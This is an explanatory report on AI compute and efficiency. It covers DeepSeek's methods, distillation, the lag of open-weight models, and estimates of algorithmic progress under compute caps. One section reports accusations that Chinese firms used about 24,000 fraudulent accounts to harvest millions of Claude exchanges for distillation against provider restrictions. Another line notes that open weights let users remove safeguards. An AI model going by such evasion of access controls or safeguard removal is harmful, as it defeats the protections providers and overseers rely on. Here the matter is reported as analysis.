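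Even with a generous allowance for these omissions, DeepSeek used its chips efficiently. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4, used about a sixth of the training compute, and scored 133 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with GPT-4's 126. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year, close to the faster rate in the table. But this compares only one pair of models, and some of the saving may have come from training V3 on GPT-4's answers.

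Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names two of DeepSeek's own innovations, both of which the company had published earlier in 2024. The first, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model stores information about all the earlier text as it writes, and DeepSeek's method compresses that information so that a chip can handle longer texts or more users.

The other, group relative policy optimization, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The training procedure has to know whether an answer was better than expected, and developers often train a second network to predict this. DeepSeek's model instead answers the same question several times, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the others:

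advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and earn one point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without the cost of a second network.

Much of the rest was already known. V3 is a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word, a design other labs had already used. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a model that reasons at length, though it revealed little about how. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but its figure for o1 is speculative.

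DeepSeek then submitted R1 for review by outside scientists and published the results in Nature in September 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said the company "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Other laboratories, including richer ones, could now check and improve the algorithms.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

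Distillation lets a developer learn from a finished model without knowing how its makers built it. The developer collects questions about a skill it wants its own model to have, such as programming, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows, and discards the bad ones. It can check code by running it and essays by having another model score them. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining questions and answers.

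A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. During distillation, the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −average of log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

The student model's training loss falls as it becomes more likely to write what the teacher model wrote. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities, not only from the tokens the teacher chose. If the teacher gives "car" 60 percent and "truck" 35 percent, the student learns that both words would fit. Outsiders who see only a model's finished text don't get this information.

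In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Citing a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, the article reports that this technique, called distillation, has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

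DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares the results. AIME is a mathematics contest for secondary-school students, MATH is an easier set of contest problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
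|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model did well on MATH, but it scored less than half as high as R1 on both harder tests. Distillation can therefore save a developer far more when the goal is one narrow skill than when it is a good general model.

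### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold shortage?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asked whether such "compute-poor" companies could use their compute efficiently enough to keep up.

Cheaper builders could try to invent better methods faster than the leaders do, and a risky idea that fails costs them less because their training runs are small. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

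Copying known methods is a more promising route for cheaper builders. Knowing only the general outline of AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar protein model within seven months. It scored 80 percent on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent, and probably took about half the compute. Anthropic reportedly reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders can copy the follower's ideas too.

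Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model by several times. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, though distillation was only one of several methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models are much cheaper to run than the larger models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only 56 percent of the time.

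These comparisons measure different things, and mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concluded that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but probably doesn't close it. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, trained with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, scored within two points of GPT-5, which was less than six months old. But the leading developers had better models by then, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

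### The American accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

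In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies accused of distillation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American labs use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using it to build competing models.

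At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, which Epoch AI thinks is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its figures are specific and come from its own records.

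The agencies allege that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling a list of models that includes Grok 4 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out in July and August 2025, after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both models, but only older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have helped train the originals. DeepSeek says that R1 didn't learn from other models' reasoning examples, but concedes that V3 was probably trained on some AI-generated text from the web.

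A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving fits their view better. That saving is large, but it can't fully explain the performance of companies with a tenth of the compute, which still have to pretrain a base model and do their own reinforcement learning.

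American developers also borrow from Chinese laboratories. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. If the Chinese laboratories lost their funding or chips, some American companies would lose a source of free improvements.

### If the leaders stopped supplying stronger models

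A frontier laboratory could keep its best model for its own use or sell access only to selected customers. Followers could still train on the answers they had already collected from older models, but those answers contain no examples of skills that only the newer model has.

A follower that lost all access to teacher models would arrive roughly 10 to 14 months later, assuming that distillation cuts its compute needs by a factor of three to five and that costs otherwise fall by a factor of 3.9 each year. If costs fell by a factor of only 1.95 each year, the delay would be about 20 to 29 months.

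The delay would probably be shorter. Followers could use one another's open-weight models as teachers, and reinforcement learning works without a teacher when software can check the answers. Rumours and job changes would also keep spreading methods. An insider blamed the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly on better defences against distillation. That delay is probably weeks or months, but Z.ai had not lost all access to stronger models.

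Withholding models would also cost the laboratories revenue. Anthropic pays for its compute largely by selling the kind of model access that distillers exploit. It could withhold its newest model for a while and still sell older ones. Followers would then learn from the older models and fall further behind the leaders' private models.

If a cut ended work at the frontier, followers could still distill the last models that the leaders released, and would probably match them within a year or so. After that they would have no stronger model to learn from and nobody to show them which ideas work. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Followers would then have to run their own experiments with far less compute than the leaders had, so progress would probably continue, but more slowly until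 their budgets grew.

### How far open-weight models lag

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day, they took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores on many random samples of the test results, and considered a closed model significantly better unless the open one came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples.

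By this lenient standard, the average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found for 2023 to October 2025. The average rises to six months if the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher.

Other analysts use different tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes half the time. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from those with private ones. Two further analyses cover only cybersecurity: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and one by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Semafor summarises in *Open-weight AI models are catching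 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Source | Basis | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| Mozilla | Time horizon | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
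| Semafor | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers prepare their models more heavily for well-known questions. A lag of four months is therefore probably too low an estimate for ordinary work, even without counting the leading laboratories' unreleased models.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had replaced it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Amazon has plenty of money and legal access to chips, but the model it released was further behind than Moonshot's, though it may keep stronger models private.

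### Released weights after a funding cut

If every frontier laboratory lost its funding tomorrow, anyone with the hardware could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro. By September 2025, people had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times from one website alone, and the company can't recall those copies. This is why Pilz and colleagues call releasing a model's weights irreversible. Users can also train an open model further, distil it into smaller ones or remove its safeguards, even if the company that made it no longer exists.

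A model's weights alone aren't enough to rebuild it from scratch. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose makers also release the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its data as fully as the standard definition of open source requires. In Switzerland, however, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Private lenders and investors could not stop a project like that by withholding money.

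Future releases of open models are less certain. Epoch AI reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024 before the company moved towards closed ones, and that Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Companies that give away weights also need to earn money, so a long restriction on money or chips might lead more of them to charge for access. New open models could then stop appearing, even though the old ones remained in use.

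### Small budgets and volunteers' machines

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with about 10^21 FLOP, for roughly $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, rebuilt it in July 2024 for $672, using eight H100s for 24 hours. By early 2026 his nanochat software could train an equally good model in three hours for about $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019, but a hobbyist who trains such a model is still very far from the frontier, since Grok 4 took about 500,000 times as much compute as the original GPT-2.

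People with small budgets get much further when they start from open weights. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open Qwen model on 1,000 problems, with reasoning they had collected from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 an hour per chip. The resulting model, s1, beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. The $14 covered only this last step. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the Qwen model, which would cost about $8 million at the same chip price, and Google had paid for the Gemini model.

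Other developers try to pool machines in different places. Training normally requires machines to exchange data continually, and the internet is far too slow for that. So in decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes. The copies diverge in between, which can waste some of the work.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. Most contributors supplied professional servers with eight H100s each rather than home computers. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 60 times as much as GPT-2 but about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4. To match Grok 4's compute within a year, volunteers would have to keep about 64,000 H100s running continuously at 25 percent of peak speed, and these chips cost tens of thousands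 of dollars each.

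## How much computing power new algorithms need

Hobbyists and small companies mostly reuse ideas that richer laboratories have already found. If money or chips ran short at the frontier, researchers would have to find new ideas with less compute, and those ideas would have to yield gains on smaller machines. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two prominent open-weight models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods to see how much compute each method saves. They have since revised their results.

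Barnett thinks limits on compute alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the improvement of methods, while Gundlach and colleagues think they may slow it substantially.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual yardstick for progress in methods comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result is a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They assumed that loss depends on a model's size and training data like this:

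loss = A ÷ (parameters × p)^α + B ÷ (training data × d)^β

Here p and d grow by a constant percentage each year, and the researchers fitted A, B, α and β to the results. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the researchers attribute the difference to better methods, which raise p and d.

On this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (plausible range 4.5 to 14.3). That rate gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold if it continued from 2014 to 2023. (Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure but start from 2012.) The total is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations may help only at certain scales, so their figure isn't good evidence that a tiny modern model could match a large old one. They also found that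 growth in compute contributed more than better methods did, accounting for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this estimation method can be biased because laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods also use more data, the equation attributes some of the gain to data and underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data, it overestimates progress.

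In controlled experiments β is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' data it is about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill first calculates, roughly, that the rate is nine times too high. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill stresses that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. The correction may be far too large, but an estimate that could be wrong by this much needs checking by experiment.

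### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they built on. The list includes the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, lower-precision arithmetic, and techniques for spreading one training run over many chips.

For each innovation, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, calculated the FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, including those they trained only for comparison, and added these up. A common approximation for a single model is:

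FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Barnett also recorded the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips. "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer, for example, trained all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s. Some figures came from correspondence with the researchers, and 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure because the papers didn't give enough detail.

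Nine innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of them perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that it would still learn. But they did need many chips. For example, researchers used hardware equal to about 480 H100s to test a 2021 technique for splitting up a training run.

The table lists some of Barnett's estimates and what that many operations would cost today, assuming, as before, that an H800 costs $2 an hour and runs at 25 percent of its peak speed.

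| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Relates all parts of a text to one another | 4 × 10^19 | $90 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Uses a chip's memory more efficiently | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,400 |
| Revised scaling law (2022) | Balances model size and training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | $236,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses what a model stores about earlier text | 1.6 × 10^23 | $350,000 |
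| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | $865,000 |

Multi-token prediction was the most expensive of the 36 algorithms, and Anthropic now spends that much on compute in about 12 minutes. All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. It would be very difficult to cut off funding for published experiments of this size, because a university or a moderately rich person could pay for most of them.

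However, the experiments are getting bigger. Leaving out the innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (with a plausible range of 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). A dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so researchers' spending per innovation nearly doubled annually. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The operations would cost about $2.3 million at today's prices, which is cheap for a company but not for most university groups.

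### Half the ideas under a strict cap

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on how much compute a developer may own or use. Barnett calculated how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. They could have developed about half with total operations limited to GPT-2's training compute, and about the same share with hardware limited to eight H100s.

Barnett concludes that American chip controls probably won't stop rival countries from inventing new methods as quickly as before, because those countries already have enough hardware to do so. DeepSeek fits this conclusion. It developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for its V3 model, though that count may be high because developers tend to cite their own work.

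The two caps would have blocked different innovations. Context parallelism, which divides a long text among many chips, took less than 10^21 FLOP but used hardware equal to about 400 H100s. By Barnett's figures, only 12 of the 36 innovations would have fit under both caps. But a developer with eight chips would have little use for many of the others. Nine innovations are known to have used hardware equal to more than eight H100s, and Barnett classifies seven of them as techniques for large-scale training.

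The result for eight H100s probably overstates what researchers could do, because it leaves out the 13 innovations without hardware figures, 12 of which used more compute than training GPT-2 did. But researchers could also run their chips for longer. Eight H100s running all year at a quarter of their peak speed would perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more compute than two-thirds of the innovations required.

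Barnett's totals include only the experiments reported in the original papers. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most of the later tests that showed it still worked in large models. They also exclude all post-training and any innovations from closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The omissions could be large, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

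If researchers really used ten times as much compute as they reported, a cap at GPT-2's level would still have allowed 14 of the 36 innovations, instead of 18. Researchers under a cap would also have a reason to design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. So although Barnett's figures are minimum estimates of the compute researchers used, they might have needed less.

A bigger weakness is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. A cap that blocked half of them might have prevented most of the progress or hardly any, depending on which half it blocked.

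### Old and new methods in small models

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much some of these methods are worth. Researchers usually treat a method's compute-equivalent gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues made it a function of scale:

compute needed with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

C is the compute that the old method needs to reach a given loss, and f(C) is the gain at that scale. If f(C) is 2 for every C, the method is equally useful to a student and to OpenAI. If f(C) rises with C, the method is scale-dependent, and a developer gets its full benefit only with a lot of compute.

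The team first took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were small:

| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Transforms signals inside the network | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 |
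| AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each weight | 1.67 |
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.87 |

Multiplying such gains together overestimates progress. The team also trained a transformer with four old components at once. Multiplying the components' individual gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Multiplication implied that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9.

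Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work best with one another. If so, putting an old part into a modern model does more harm than the same part did in an old model, which makes the newer part look more valuable than it was. They estimate from other research that better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) add a further gain of less than tenfold. The total gain in small models is then less than 100-fold, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

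### Gains that grow with scale

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and plotted loss against compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss. The results closely followed these curves:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows because its exponent is larger (0.093 versus 0.067). At the same loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's rises in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute and 0.28 is 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles this ratio. It was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at 4.4, and it would have been about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

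The transformers with old components and those with modern ones had almost the same exponent, so the newer components seem to help about equally at every scale tested. The choice of optimizer, the rule for adjusting weights, also made little difference to the exponent.

A second scale-dependent change was the revision of the scaling laws. In 2020, OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The two recommendations give similar results for small models but diverge as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer recommendation using the published equations, not experiments. They also assumed that developers had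 followed the 2020 advice, which some may not have done.

They then extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023:

total gain = 352 (transformer) × 3.7 (revised scaling law) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. On that basis, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokenisers and many small innovations could explain the difference, but so could an error in the extrapolation.

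That extrapolation spans a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute, from the largest experimental runs to the level of 2023. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. All the final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips, so they would have been legal under either of Barnett's caps. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860, even if the small-scale results are exactly right. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

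The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, LSTMs might have scaled better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for scale-dependence conclusive, which seems too strong for a result from such small models. The general direction is more believable than the exact figures, partly because other researchers had already found that transformers scale better than LSTMs in speech modelling.

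### Progress with frozen compute

Much of the apparent progress in AI methods may come from growth in compute. If developers invented nothing after the transformer but trained larger ones every year, their models would still become more compute-efficient each year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary transformer. This apparent progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

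*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with a simple equation:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose a model's capability is the quality of its algorithms (A) multiplied by its training compute (T), but any A above T adds nothing. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 200 has no effect until T grows. Real algorithms depend less on compute than this, since components like rotary encoding help even small models, but the example shows how a freeze on compute could make good ideas temporarily useless.

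Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers.

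Some newer evidence suggests that even more of the progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

However, the largest training runs use hundreds of millions of times more compute than 10^18 FLOP. A laboratory whose compute froze at today's level would keep all the scale-dependent gains it already has, and nobody has measured how many more ideas could be found at that scale. Forethought argues that larger experiments may make new kinds of improvement possible, so if compute were frozen at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP, progress could be faster than the history of small models suggests.

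### Newer estimates

More recent studies have mostly found rates close to the original one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, using the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5-fold a year.

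*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency. The most heavily weighted estimate uses the falling price of open-weight models to measure the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability, not to train it.

| Source | Basis | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model losses, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
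| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated along the growth in compute to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Forethought | Earlier version of the same experiments, compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | 3.5 times |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5 times (1.5 to 7.5) |

Small differences between the central estimates of the yearly rate become large over time. Even if chips got no cheaper, a result that costs $500 million today would cost about $20 million in five years at a rate of 1.9 times a year, and about $1 million at 3.5 times a year. Three of the rates come mainly from comparing models that developers had already released, so Whitfill's objection may apply to them.

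Mertens and colleagues agree with Gundlach and colleagues about the frontier. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to large amounts of compute, and expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute grows more slowly. This result partly depends on estimates for closed models such as GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published.

The results for smaller models are harder to reconcile with the theory that most gains need scale. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. At the same scale, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as small, little-known ones. Even within one company, models' efficiency varied by a factor of about 40.

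Part of the explanation may be that Mertens and colleagues measured finished models, while Gundlach and colleagues tested only certain pretraining methods. A finished small model can also benefit from better data, post-training, preparation for a particular test and distillation from a stronger model. Of these, only distillation depends on someone else continuing to train larger models.

### Cheap to find, expensive to use

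Barnett's conclusions are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the compute needed to discover an idea is different from the compute needed to benefit from it. The table combines figures from both. The small-scale figure for the scaling law is calculated at 10^20 FLOP using Gundlach and colleagues' formula, and the other small-scale figures come from their experiments.

| Idea | Compute used to develop it | Gain at small scale | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
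|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | About 6 | 352 |
| Revised scaling law | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | About 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Rotary position encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.44 | Probably similar |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.17 | Probably similar |

The transformer took very little compute to develop, but its full value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have let researchers invent it but kept them from getting most of the benefit. The revised scaling law took about 2,600 times as much compute to develop, so the same cap would have blocked it. The cap would also have prevented the large training runs that the law is mainly used to plan.

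Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already divided innovations in this way in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They tested several in small GPT-style models at two sizes. The ones they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse, but roughly matched the standard method as the models grew. They concluded that hardware limits might slow progress but couldn't prevent all of it.

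Their result suggests another way a shortage of compute could slow research. A researcher who can run only small experiments may reject an idea that would have worked in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues make the same argument. This effect wouldn't show up in Barnett's count, which includes only ideas that somebody recognised as useful.

The transformer's advantage was easy to recognise, though. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that in the original 2017 translation tests, it matched or beat the best earlier system with less than a twentieth of the compute. An idea that is clearly better in small tests can attract money for larger ones. Nobody knows how many other ideas fail in small tests but would succeed in large ones, since researchers seldom fund a large test of an idea that failed a small one.

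A spending freeze would do little to stop frontier laboratories from running experiments like those Barnett catalogued, because even the typical experiment projected for 2028 would be a trivial expense for a company with today's chips. The laboratories would lose the extra gains from applying good ideas in ever larger models. Small builders would still benefit from new methods that work at any scale, but on Gundlach and colleagues' evidence, most of these methods each save less than half the compute, and they save less in combination than separately.

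Scale-dependence also affects what governments might need to restrict. If methods improve more slowly at a fixed scale than Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer. Forethought argues that this weakens the case for also banning research on algorithms, as some proposed treaties would. If training runs instead keep growing, restricting research would probably achieve little, because the advantage of a scale-dependent idea becomes easier to notice as compute grows. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM on today's machines. Researchers who missed such an idea during a chip shortage could therefore find it quickly once chips returned.

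## Forecasts of progress when computing power grows more slowly

Shortages of power, capital or finished data centres would more likely slow the growth of compute than stop it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of AI models' time horizons halves too.

The time horizons come from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold each year. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

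### How the model works

The model has four main quantities. Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. Two equations connect them:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, F is a rule that turns effective compute (A × C) into a time horizon. The second equation is a standard economic model of research. Its left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the speed of improvement at that moment. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

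Growth rates here are logarithmic. Halving the growth of something that quadruples every year means that it doubles every year. With that convention, the first equation gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth of the algorithms:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

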